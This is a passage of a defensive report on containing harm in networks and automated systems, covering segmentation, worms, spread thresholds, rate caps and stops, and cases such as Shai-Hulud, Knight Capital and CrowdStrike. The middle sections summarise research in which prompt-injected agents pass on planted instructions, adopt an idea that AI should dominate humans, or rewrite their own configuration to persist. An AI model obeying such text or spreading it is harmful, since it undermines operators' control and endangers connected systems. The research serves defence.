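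In another study from the laboratory, *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues used software to search for good designs. The software started with an undivided network and repeatedly split or merged segments, moved connections, and changed how often the defender patched and cleaned machines. A second model estimated how much of the time an intruder would be present in each segment. It used published data about flaws, including, for instance, that a typical service acquires a new flaw every 65 days and that attackers have an exploit five days later.

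With patching every 30 days, an intruder was present in the undivided network 67% of the time. When the software optimized only to limit disruption to users' work, it set patching to every 46 days, and the figure rose to 81%. When it optimized only for security, it created nine segments, and an intruder was present in the average segment 16.5% of the time. When it gave roughly equal weight to security, cost and users' work, it created fewer segments but placed some of them several steps from the internet, and the figure fell to 13%.

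Placing several boundaries in front of a segment helps because an intruder needs a new exploit for each one. If each boundary fails independently in 10% of attacks, an intruder gets through three boundaries in 0.1% of them. Three firewalls of the same model with the same flaw would provide much less protection.

The search was meant to find the most secure design, but the nine-segment design it returned is less secure than the one behind the 13% result. The search probably stopped too early, after only 50 rounds. The starting network also had 15 services connecting it to the internet, while the software could choose designs with as few as three, so some of the improvement may come from having fewer ways in. Wagner and colleagues had not yet tested the designs on real or emulated networks.

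Attack emulation comes closer to practice, because people or programs attack real machines on a test network. Illumio, which sells segmentation software, paid the consultancy Bishop Fox to emulate a ransomware attack. In 2022 Illumio announced that segmentation combined with detection software had stopped the attack in under ten minutes, about four times as fast as detection alone. The result is evidence that well-configured rules can contain a known kind of attack, but it is weak evidence about the rules at an ordinary company, where exceptions have built up over years.

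### Thousands of vacuum cleaners on one message server

Devices in separate networks can still affect each other if they share a message server. Many connected devices use a messaging standard called MQTT. Each device connects to a server, called a broker, rather than directly to other devices. It publishes messages under a topic, and others subscribe to the topics they want. In an example from *When Machines Can't Talk*, by Maggi, Vosseler and Quarta, a reactor's sensor publishes its temperature under `/station1/substation3/reactor3/temperature`. The control software subscribes to `/station1/substation3/#`, where the `#` stands for any ending, and receives messages from every reactor in that substation.

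A device that subscribes to `#` alone requests every message on the server. The server therefore needs a rule for each device, for example that vacuum cleaner 123 may read and write only topics that begin with `/vacuum/123/`. Without such rules, any device with a valid login can read every other device's messages and may also be able to publish commands to them. A home firewall cannot prevent this, because each device needs its outbound connection to the server.

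In 2018 many MQTT servers did not require a login. Maggi and colleagues, two of whom worked for the security company Trend Micro, scanned the internet for exposed servers, acting as a casual attacker with modest resources. In nearly four months they collected 209,944,707 messages from 78,549 servers. Some messages contained passwords and details of internal networks. Companies also used such servers to deliver commands and software updates, which made the servers part of the control plane. The count is eight years old, so it is weak evidence of how many servers are exposed today.

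A case from February 2026 shows that requiring a login is not enough to limit what someone can reach. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. Using an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that identified him as its owner. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. He could watch live camera feeds, switch on microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw to The Verge, a technology news site.

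In terms of the four conditions for reach, DJI's server checked the credential but not the permission, and published accounts agree that this was the cause. DroneXL (2026) explains that the server had no access rules for individual topics, so any authenticated client could subscribe to all of them. Android Authority likewise reports that DJI did not tie the login to a specific device.

The reported numbers differ slightly. TechSpot gives roughly 6,700 vacuums, or more than 10,000 devices including DJI's portable power stations on the same system. Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity team, in *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, gives about 7,000 active devices. The coverage goes back to Azdoufal's discovery and a few early reports, so these counts are not independent.

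The vacuums were in thousands of homes, each with its own network and router, which is finer segmentation than almost any company achieves. But the server joined them into one flat network. A rule for each device would have cut Azdoufal's reach from over 10,000 devices to one. DJI fixed the problem with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. According to DroneXL, at least one other vulnerability was still open on 17 February.

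The same check applies inside a company where AI agents or scripts exchange work through a shared queue. An administrator can log in with one agent's credential and subscribe to every topic. This test takes a few minutes and should return only that agent's own messages. The queue should also reject a harmless message published to another agent's topic with the same credential.

### Why projects stall, and what half a project achieves

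Many organisations don't know exactly which machines and programs their work depends on, as Wagner and colleagues point out, so they can't predict what a new boundary will interrupt. Suppose 1,000 machines need five connections each, and the company has identified 99% of those connections. If it enforces all the new rules on the same day, the other 50 fail at once. Managers then have a strong reason to switch the rules off, because staff notice the failures immediately and nobody sees the attacks that the boundaries prevented.

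Old equipment is another obstacle. In a March 2024 report on its ransomware attack, the British Library acknowledged that it could not immediately stop lateral movement because it had a mix of modern and legacy systems. "No perimeter can be made entirely secure," the library wrote in a passage that Illumio quotes, and it called segmentation essential for limiting the damage. Yet old machines often can't run the software that microsegmentation needs. CISA suggests replacing them where possible, and otherwise using network firewalls to limit connections to and from them.

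In *A Model of Network Porosity*, Riordan, Lippmann and colleagues (2016) call dividing a network for security "more of an art than a science" and add that later changes to the network can break the assumptions behind even a good design. Maintenance also grows with the number of segments, though nobody has a reliable formula for how fast. In their search for good designs, Wagner and colleagues assumed exponential growth, under which 20 segments need about 12 times as much maintenance as ten.

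CISA recommends working through the organisation one part at a time, in four phases:

1. Choose a group of resources to separate, such as one application.
2. Find everything that the group depends on and everything that depends on it.
3. Compare possible rules and choose one that lets the work continue.
4. Test the rules, then enforce them.

The test usually runs in a permissive mode, in which the firewall reports forbidden connections but lets them through. The administrators change the rules to allow any necessary connections they had missed, then begin to block the rest. If they switch 50 machines at a time to blocking in the example above, each step breaks two or three necessary connections instead of 50, and they can undo one step without undoing the others.

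One agency that CISA describes began with coarse boundaries between its data centre, servers and users. It then chose an easy application for its first fine-grained segment, so that staff could learn, and tested each change with a small group of users. Another agency was moving to the cloud and built segmentation into each application as it moved. A third sent traffic from its branch offices and remote workers through a central service, and closed the direct routes to each application only after all its users had switched. CISA gives no figures for cost, duration or attacks contained, so the three cases are useful as examples of how to segment a network.

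Dividing a network in phases brings benefits early. Suppose a company with a flat network of 1,000 machines moves 50 at a time into a new segment, with no connections between segments. The formula for unequal segments gives the expected size of the affected segment at each stage.

| Machines moved | Segments | Expected size of the affected segment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2 | 905 |
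| 250 | 6 | 575 |
| 500 | 11 | 275 |
| 950 | 20 | 50 |

Moving the first 50 machines reduces the expected size of a compromise by 95 machines, while moving the last 50 reduces it by only 5. A project that stops after 500 machines achieves 76% of the reduction with about half the work. Stopping there and spending the remaining budget on the management server may be sensible, provided that the most valuable machines have already been moved.

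The table counts only boundaries that block traffic. A company that has written rules for all 1,000 machines but left those rules in permissive mode is still in the first row. So each group needs a date when blocking begins and a named person who must explain any delay.

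## Stopping harmful content from spreading between machines

Even a well-segmented network allows some connections between machines, and content that copies itself can spread over them. Each machine it affects becomes another source, so the damage depends on how many more machines each one affects.

The harmful content may be code, such as a worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually by exploiting a flaw or using a stolen credential. Moore, Shannon and colleagues describe the 2001 worm Code Red v2 in *Internet Quarantine*. The worm tried random internet addresses, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server, and infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours.

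The harmful content may also be text, such as a prompt injection that instructs the agent reading it to pass it on. If the agent complies, the text spreads without any machine having to run foreign code, and every connection it uses may be permitted. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) distinguishes such text from a worm that uses a language model to plan its break-ins. That kind of worm still has to get into each machine, so limits on routes and credentials work against it as they do against a human intruder.

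### The spread threshold

If each affected agent sends the content to *k* others, and a fraction *p* of the recipients pass it on, then each affected agent produces on average

*R* = *k* × *p*

more. With *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.15, *R* is 1.5. One affected agent leads to 1.5 others, those lead to 2.25, and the tenth round adds about 58. With *k* = 5, *R* is 0.75 and each round is smaller than the one before. The expected total, including the first agent, is then

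1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) = 4.

Halving the number of contacts therefore turns a possible company-wide outbreak into one that affects four agents on average.

Chance strongly affects whether an outbreak survives its early stage. If recipients respond independently and *R* is 1.5, all ten of the first agent's messages fail 20% of the time, and about 37% of outbreaks eventually die out. A company that has seen two outbreaks die out therefore can't conclude that its *R* is below 1. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, used the same kind of model to design a defence that stops worms at this early stage.

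The fraction *p* also depends on time, because an affected agent may keep trying to pass the content on. If it has a 15% chance per day of succeeding with each contact, the chance over three days is 1 − 0.85³ = 39%. With five contacts, *R* is 0.75 if someone stops each affected agent after one day and 1.9 if they stop it after three.

### Why hubs matter

Agents rarely have equal numbers of links. Suppose 90 agents have 2 links each and 10 hubs have 20 each. The hubs are 10% of the agents but hold 200 of the 380 link ends, so content that travels along a random link arrives at a hub 53% of the time. From a hub it can leave by 19 other links, and from an ordinary agent by one. Content therefore has an average of about 10.5 onward links after each arrival, and spread can take off once *p* exceeds 1/10.5, or about 0.095.

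Newman (2002), in *Exact solutions of epidemic models on networks*, derived the general result, which for a given pattern of links amounts to

critical *p* = mean degree / (mean squared degree − mean degree),

where an agent's degree is its number of links. The example gives 3.8 / (43.6 − 3.8). If all 100 agents had 4 links, the threshold would be 4 / (16 − 4) = 0.33. The even network has slightly more links in total, yet it withstands content that is more than three times as infectious. The difference is large below the threshold too. At *p* = 0.09, Newman's formula for the average outbreak gives about 7 agents in a large network with hubs and 1.5 in an even one.

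Limiting the links of a few hubs therefore raises the threshold a lot. If the ten hubs had 10 links each and the other agents still had 2, the threshold would rise from 0.095 to 0.26. In one of Newman's examples, where the most connected people have extremely many contacts, a limit on contacts that affects 1.3% of the population raises the threshold from zero to 0.52.

The formula assumes that the network is random apart from the number of links each agent has. *Epidemics and vaccination on weighted graphs* (2011) explains that large networks of this kind have few short loops. Content therefore seldom returns to an agent that already has it. Agents in a company, however, usually work in teams whose members all contact each other, so much of the content goes to agents that already have it, and an outbreak tends to be smaller than the formula predicts. If the hubs mainly link to one another,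 content can spread widely at a lower *p* than the formula gives.

How far harmful content spreads also depends on the direction of the links between agents. *The structure and function of complex networks* points out that the networks that carry computer viruses normally have one-way links. A reporting agent that reads from 20 others and writes to none can't pass harmful content on to other agents, but one that also writes to 20 can act as a hub for spreading it. Parisel's graph of influence between agents would show the difference.

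### The Shai-Hulud worm

Shai-Hulud, a worm discovered in September 2025, spread through credentials and publishing rights. It attacked npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, which are pieces of code that programmers download and build into their own software. The accounts in NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) and TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* give this cycle:

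1. A programmer installs an infected package, and the malware runs on the programmer's machine.
2. It searches the machine for credentials, including tokens for GitHub and keys for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It sends them to the attacker and uploads them to a public repository named Shai-Hulud.
3. It logs in to npm as that programmer.
4. It inserts itself into other packages that the programmer is allowed to publish, and publishes new versions.
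5. Other programmers install those versions.

CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reports that the campaign began with a package called @ctrl/tinycolor and compromised over 180 packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), dated the same day, gives over 500. Neither figure shows how many machines the worm reached.

In this case *k* is the number of people who install an infected version before the registry removes it, and *p* is the fraction whose machines hold a credential that can publish packages. A popular package is a hub because many people install it. If 2,000 people install an infected version and one in a thousand of their machines holds such a credential, *R* is 2. Network boundaries would not have helped much, because programmers' machines have good reason to contact npm.

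npm responded by tightening the rules for publishing, including required two-factor authentication when programmers publish from their own machines, TAG Security reports. This reduces *p*, since a stolen token is no longer enough. Companies can reduce *k* by waiting before they install new versions, as a specialist quoted in *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* recommends. If the registry removes infected versions within two days, a company that waits a week never installs one. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so those need an exception. It works partly because other people install first and discover the problem. If everyone waited, discovery would depend on automated scanning. The threat did not end in September, as BeyondMachines later reported a second wave that hit packages from Zapier, PostHog and Postman.

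### Text that agents pass on

Two research projects showed in 2024 that harmful text could spread between AI systems. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that Morris II used self-copying prompts that spread like a worm through applications built on generative AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Prompt Infection, by Lee and Tiwari, which made agents that received planted instructions repeat them to the agents they dealt with. Both projects used models that are now old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current agents.

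*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models. A mind virus is an idea or goal that leads agents that adopt it to spread it. Six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. The researchers planted an idea in one agent's instructions and let that agent do nothing but send direct messages. They counted another agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

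When the first agent could message all the others, harmless ideas such as a devotion to whales spread among agents running most of the models. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. (The researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme.) When the first agent could message only one other, which then had to persuade the rest, the ideas barely spread. But the researchers had developed the texts on the fully connected network, and a text developed for the longer route might spread further.

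In a second experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and exchange messages, then lose all memory of the conversation except what they had written to files. Some texts developed for these conditions survived ten meetings because agents copied them into files that later sessions would read. The ideas often changed as they spread, and the altered versions kept spreading. A brief warning in each agent's instructions gave almost complete immunity. The researchers conclude that the threat is real but limited at present. However, they developed the texts by repeatedly selecting the ones that spread best, and an attacker could run the same selection against agents that carry the warning.

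*AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on a widely used agent framework, tested under controlled conditions with five models. A single message made the agent change its own configuration, so that the message's content survived restarts and the agent passed it to every new agent it met. The framework had controls that could break this cycle, but they were off in every public configuration examined.

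### When more links help

Network shape matters little if almost every exposure succeeds. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 30 agents exchanged files in each of 12 runs. Among agents that had at least five turns, 93% of those with many readers and 92% of those with few eventually became infected. The well-connected agents were infected earlier, largely because the schedule gave them earlier turns.

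When content is less infectious, the network's shape can decide whether *R* is above 1. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found that unsupported claims spread between agents with an *R* of 0.86 in a ring and 1.21 in a network with a few very large hubs. *Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a comparable figure of 1.39 for fully connected agents that pick up each other's preferences when judging work. This evidence is weaker because it comes from four runs, and the influence of one agent on another averaged at most 0.30. With three agents, influences of that size can't produce more than about 0.6, so most of the 1.39 probably comes from the weight the calculation gives to each agent's own earlier view.

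Extra links can also protect a group. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied agents that discuss a question and adjust their opinions, with one attacker who never changes its mind. They used a model from the social sciences in which each agent's new opinion is a weighted average of its original view, its current view and its neighbours' views, and found that it closely matched how language-model agents behave. For six agents, with the honest ones giving half their effective weight to others, their formulas give the attacker this share of the group's final opinion:

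| Attacker's position | Share of the final opinion |
|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 58% |
| Fully connected network | 31% |
| Edge of a star | 23% |

An equal share would be 17%. The centre of the star is dangerous because the other agents hear from nobody else, whereas each honest agent in the fully connected network also hears from four other honest ones. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) found a similar effect when researchers planted a bias in one of five agents. The bias in the final decision was weaker in a ring, where the first agent hears from the last and decides again, than in a chain, where the last agent's decision is final.

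Adding links between agents speeds the spread of harmful content that needs only one successful exposure, because each link is another chance for it to succeed. If the content has to outweigh other opinions, more links weaken its influence, because each honest neighbour counts against it. An engineer therefore has to know whether an agent will act on a single message. If it will, cutting links is safer. If a group decides by discussion, it needs enough agents with independent opinions, and no agent should be the only source for all the others.

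### Fewer links, fixed forms and separate memory

Every defence against spread makes it harder for agents to work together in some way.

| Defence | Mainly reduces | What it costs cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer links between agents | *k* | Agents can't ask for help outside their list |
| Fixed fields instead of free text | *p* | Agents can't report anything the form leaves out |
| A warning in each agent's instructions | *p* | Agents may refuse unusual but legitimate requests |
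| Separate memory | *k* and time | Agents repeat work that others have already done |
| A limit on new contacts | *k* per hour | Tasks that need many new contacts slow down |
| Quarantine | Time | Isolated agents stop contributing, including healthy ones |

Because *R* is the product of *k* and *p*, moderate cuts to both can bring it below 1. Cutting *k* from 10 to 7 and *p* from 0.15 to 0.10 reduces *R* from 1.5 to 0.7, and the expected outbreak is then about three agents.

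Fixed fields work best for routine exchanges. A warehouse agent might send the delivery agent a parcel number, a date and one of six status codes, while a short program between them rejects everything else. Those fields have no room for an instruction, but the warehouse agent also can't use them to report a leaking parcel, so it needs a separate channel for remarks to a person. Training models to distinguish instructions from data offers less protection because, as *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* notes, it does not directly address text saved in a file and loaded in a later session.

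Content in shared memory can reach more agents and keep spreading for longer. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, one infected file stayed in the workflow and three more agents read it later. Checking the memory with a filter may not be enough. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that toxic material still had a small but measurable effect on agents' behaviour after a classifier had rated the memory clean. Undoing the damage is also much harder when memory is shared, according to *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026). A company that can't fully separate its agents' memories could let all agents read a common store but require a person or a strict program to approve each addition.

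### A limit on new contacts

A worm typically contacts many machines it has never contacted before, while an ordinary computer mostly returns to the same few. Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed a limit based on this difference. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built it at Hewlett-Packard:

1. The throttle keeps a list of the five machines most recently contacted. Connections to these go through at once.
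2. Other connections wait in a queue, and the throttle releases one destination per second.
3. If the queue reaches 100, the throttle blocks all new connections.

The throttle releases one connection to a new machine each second, so a worm that tries 20 a second adds 19 to the queue each second and should fill it in about 5.3 seconds. In the test, this took 5.4 seconds, and the throttle let five connections through. It stopped Nimda, a real and much faster worm, in a quarter of a second. Legitimate programs that briefly exceed the limit are delayed but don't fail.

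A throttle protects machines other than the one it runs on, so its value depends on how many machines have one. On a test network of 16 vulnerable machines without throttles, the Nimda worm infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the machines made little difference to that time. With throttles on three quarters, Nimda infected only about half the machines in the same period, and with throttles on all of them it didn't spread.

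Moore and colleagues estimated that Williamson's original proposal could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten, but that its growth would remain exponential. Twycross and Williamson's version also cuts a machine off when its queue fills, but only a fast worm fills the queue. A worm that tries one new machine per second could reach 86,400 a day without triggering the block.

An agent that normally deals with five colleagues would need a much lower limit, perhaps three new recipients a day. Williamson observed that in instant messaging, a throttle most affects users with long contact lists, so it weakens hubs without anyone having to identify them. But the throttle doesn't stop self-spreading text from reaching an agent's usual contacts. An agent that has to warn 200 customers about a recall would need an exception to the limit.

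### Quarantine

Quarantine shortens the time in which an affected machine can affect others. Moore and colleagues simulated it for a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine making ten attempts per second to spread the worm. They compared blocking the addresses of infected machines with blocking traffic that contains the worm's recognisable code. To keep infections to 1% after a day, every machine had to block a newly infected address within 20 minutes, while blocking by content met the same target with a delay of up to two hours.

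The 20 minutes follow from the spread threshold. Random attempts across 4.3 billion addresses find a vulnerable machine on average every

4.3 billion / (360,000 × 10) ≈ 1,200 seconds,

or 20 minutes. If quarantine takes less time than that, each infected machine infects fewer than one other and *R* is below 1. Blocking by content gives more time because a single update stops every copy.

These results assume that every machine takes part. When the 100 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, they covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm making 100 attempts per second still infected at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the providers reacted, because it used the few routes they didn't cover. Inside a company, harmful content could likewise keep spreading through one shared folder or message queue outside the quarantine.

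Blocking by content is less promising for text that agents pass on, because they often rephrase it. Blocking by sender works whatever the wording, but it has to be quick. *INFA-Guard* (2026) points out that infection must come through a direct neighbour, so defenders can narrow the search for infected agents by checking which agents had contact with each other. Shared files have to count as neighbours too, because otherwise a file written by a quarantined agent keeps infecting others.

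A model in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) shows how fast clean-up has to be. Agents chat in pairs, and if *f* is the fraction affected, the next round's fraction is

*f* + ½*βf*(1 − *f*) − *γf*,

where *β* is the chance that a healthy agent catches the content from an affected partner and *γ* is the chance that an affected agent recovers. With *β* = 0.6 and *γ* = 0.1, the content settles at two thirds of the agents and stays there. It dies out if *γ* is 0.3 or more. Some defences speed up recovery by steering all agents towards the same "cure", but this doesn't restore what each agent was doing before. Restoring each affected agent separately preserves its role, though it takes more work.

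False alarms limit how aggressive quarantine can be. If a company has 500 agents and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of them each day, five healthy agents stop work daily. Also isolating ten contacts of each flagged agent could stop 55 agents, or 11% of the total. The contacts could instead keep working but send nothing until someone has checked them and the files they wrote.

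## Limiting the speed and scale of automated actions

A throttle limits how many machines harmful content can reach before someone intervenes. The same kind of limit works on harm that involves no intruder and doesn't spread. An autonomous system can delete the wrong records with a valid credential and a valid command, then repeat the mistake thousands of times. The total is

damage = rate × time until stopped.

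An agent that wrongly deletes 10 records a second deletes 3,600 if staff take six minutes to stop it, and 1,800 if they take three. With a cap of 20 deletions an hour, it deletes 20 and then has to wait.

### Setting a cap

A cap limits the number of actions in a period, and a budget limits the total for a whole task or week. Operators usually need both. An agent that wrongly deletes 20 records an hour, within its hourly cap, will delete about 1,200 in the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning. A budget of 100 deletions a week would stop it after five hours. Muruaga's delegation budgets also limit totals.

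An hourly cap is weaker if the enforcement point restarts its count on the hour. With a cap of 20 deletions, an agent can delete 20 records at 9:59 and another 20 at 10:00. An allowance that refills gradually prevents this burst. If it holds at most *b* actions and refills at *r* per hour, the agent can take at most *b* + *rt* actions in *t* hours. With *b* and *r* both at 20, the agent can take at most 22 actions in any six minutes.

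An operator can choose the limit by looking up the busiest legitimate hours in the logs and comparing the cost of false stops with the cost of a runaway. Suppose a runaway happens once every two years, staff end it after six minutes, each wrongly deleted record costs $200, and each false stop costs $500 in lost work.

| Cap per hour | False stops a year | Yearly cost of false stops | Expected yearly cost of runaways | Total |
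|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | $6,000 | $1,000 | $7,000 |
| 20 | 2 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 50 | 0.5 | $250 | $5,000 | $5,250 |
| No cap | 0 | $0 | $360,000 | $360,000 |

The cap of 20 costs the least, but even the most expensive of the three costs only 2% as much as having no cap. An operator who can't estimate these figures well should therefore still set a cap and adjust it later.

### Circuit breakers

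A circuit breaker blocks further calls after repeated errors. After a set time, it lets a few calls through as a test and resumes normal service if they succeed.

The threshold depends on how often calls fail in normal operation. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, 2% of them fail at random, and the breaker checks them in batches of 20. A threshold of three errors per batch would stop healthy work about once every three days, while a threshold of five would do so about once every year and a half. With the threshold at five, a fault that makes half the calls fail would still trip the breaker in the first batch 99% of the time.

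A circuit breaker that only counts errors won't trip when harmful commands succeed. It must also track another signal, such as whether the actions going out match the work that came in. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no such check on 1 August 2012.

### Knight Capital's order router

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a failure in the router Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. In 2005 it moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 technicians installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch, but one of them failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

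When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began running Power Peg for orders with that switch turned on. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and lost over $460 million.

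The main control Knight lacked was an automatic stop tied to the size of those positions. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where they accumulated, but exceeding the limit did not block any orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit in the first second. At that average rate, even an automatic stop at $100 million would have halted the router after about 41 seconds, and the loss would have been about $7 million if it grew in proportion to the positions.

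Knight relied on people to watch a monitoring tool that did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when volumes were high. Another part of its order system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The SEC suggests comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, which would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

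Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails, starting at 8:01 that morning, that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If the first message had blocked the router from starting, Knight would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened.

Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes. It tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) later announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying its findings.

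### A stop that doesn't depend on the system

Knight's technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have stopped the trading even if no one knew the cause, but Knight had no procedure for when staff should do so.

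An independent stop has to work even if the autonomous system doesn't respond to it. It can be a firewall rule that blocks the system's network traffic or a switch that cuts its power. The person on duty needs authority to use the stop without a manager's approval, and credentials that the system doesn't have. Revoking the system's own credentials may be too slow, because some services accept a revoked token until it expires.

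Staff should stop a system when

*p* × loss per minute × minutes needed to find the cause > cost of stopping,

where *p* is the probability that something is really wrong. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. If a pause would have cost $1 million in business and the diagnosis would have taken ten minutes, stopping was worthwhile at any *p* above 1%. Few people would act on a 1% suspicion unless a written rule told them to.

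Some systems can't safely stop halfway through an action. A car has to leave the motorway before it stops, and a payment system should finish or reverse a transfer that has already left one account. For these systems, the stop should block new actions and bring the system to a safe state.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

In a staged release, an operator sends a change to a small group of machines, waits, and sends it to larger groups if nothing goes wrong. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. But the trading programme that used the code didn't start until 1 August, so the wait could not reveal the fault.

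The security company CrowdStrike sent out an update without a staged release. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks, and the company regularly sends it files describing new attack methods. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it at 05:27. The file crashed about 8.5 million computers in those 78 minutes, a figure from ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*.

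The file required Falcon to check 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. Earlier files had worked in March and April, which gave CrowdStrike confidence in the July release, but those files accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

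CrowdStrike already released new versions of Falcon in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The attack-description files bypassed these stages. CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data, not code, and designed them so that it could respond quickly to new threats. If the first group had contained one in a thousand of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped the release there, about 8,500 computers would have failed. It has since started releasing the files to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with waiting periods, and has given customers more control over when they receive them.

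The first group must be larger to catch rarer faults. If a fault affects a fraction *q* of machines, a random group of about 3/*q* machines has a 95% chance of including at least one affected machine. Catching a fault that affects one machine in 100 takes about 300 machines, and catching one that affects one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. The waiting period must be longer than the fault takes to appear, which may be a month for a fault in a monthly payroll run.

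Waiting does harm when the update protects against an attack that is already spreading. If the attack compromises one in 100,000 unprotected machines each hour, a six-hour delay for 8.5 million machines leads to about 510 break-ins. If one update in 10,000 crashes every machine, releasing updates to all the machines at once causes an average of 850 crashes per update. A break-in may well do more damage than a crash, so six hours could be too long. But a ten-minute wait would allow only about 14 break-ins, and it would probably have exposed the July fault, because machines crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of message between programs. A false alarm that halts a release also delays protection.

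Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't received it but did not restart those that had crashed. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines running Falcon were online.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Caps and staged releases depend on harm building up over many actions, but on 19 October 2025 a single automated deletion made DynamoDB, a major Amazon Web Services (AWS) database, unreachable across the Northern Virginia region. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly produces plans listing the network addresses where customers can find the service. Three copies of a second program, called Enactors, independently put those plans into effect.

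1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Enactor B applied a much newer plan and started a clean-up to delete old ones.
3. Enactor A finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one. It did not repeat its check.
4. The clean-up deleted Enactor A's plan because it was old, although it was now in use.

The deletion removed all the addresses for the regional service. It also left the automation unable to apply any further plan, so staff had to repair the records by hand. They finished more than two and a half hours later.

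A single deletion was enough to cause this failure, so a cap on the number of deletions would not have prevented it. The clean-up lacked a check on the result at the moment of deletion. It could have blocked any deletion that would remove a plan in use or leave the service with no addresses. Both rules have an obvious threshold, and a false stop would do little harm, since an old plan would remain in storage for longer. AWS disabled both programs worldwide and said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning them on again.

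Later that morning, a different automated system removed working equipment. AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, regularly test those servers and take failing ones out of service. New servers had entered service before their network settings arrived, so some tests failed even though the equipment was healthy, and the system removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers switched off the system's automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which ended the connection errors.

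AWS is now adding a "velocity control" that caps how much capacity one load balancer can remove in such a failover. A reasonable limit is the spare capacity. If an application has ten servers and needs seven, the automation may remove three without human approval. If four are really broken, the fourth stays in service and one request in seven fails until a person steps in.

The recovery also caused an overload. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect so many at once that attempts expired before they finished, and it queued them again. Jarmak warns that unlimited retries add load just when a system has the least capacity, and recommends reserving some capacity for recovery. AWS's engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines. Because of these limits, customers who tried to start new servers kept getting refusals for hours afterwards.

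The outage also affected tools that people might need in an emergency. AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery, and many customers had trouble signing in to its management console for about an hour and a half. An operator who relied on that console for an emergency stop might not have been able to use it.

### Backups that the deleting system can't reach

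When every limit fails, the damage depends on whether the data can be restored. In the database incident Jarmak analyses, a cap would only have slowed the loss of the live data and its backups, because the same failure could reach both.

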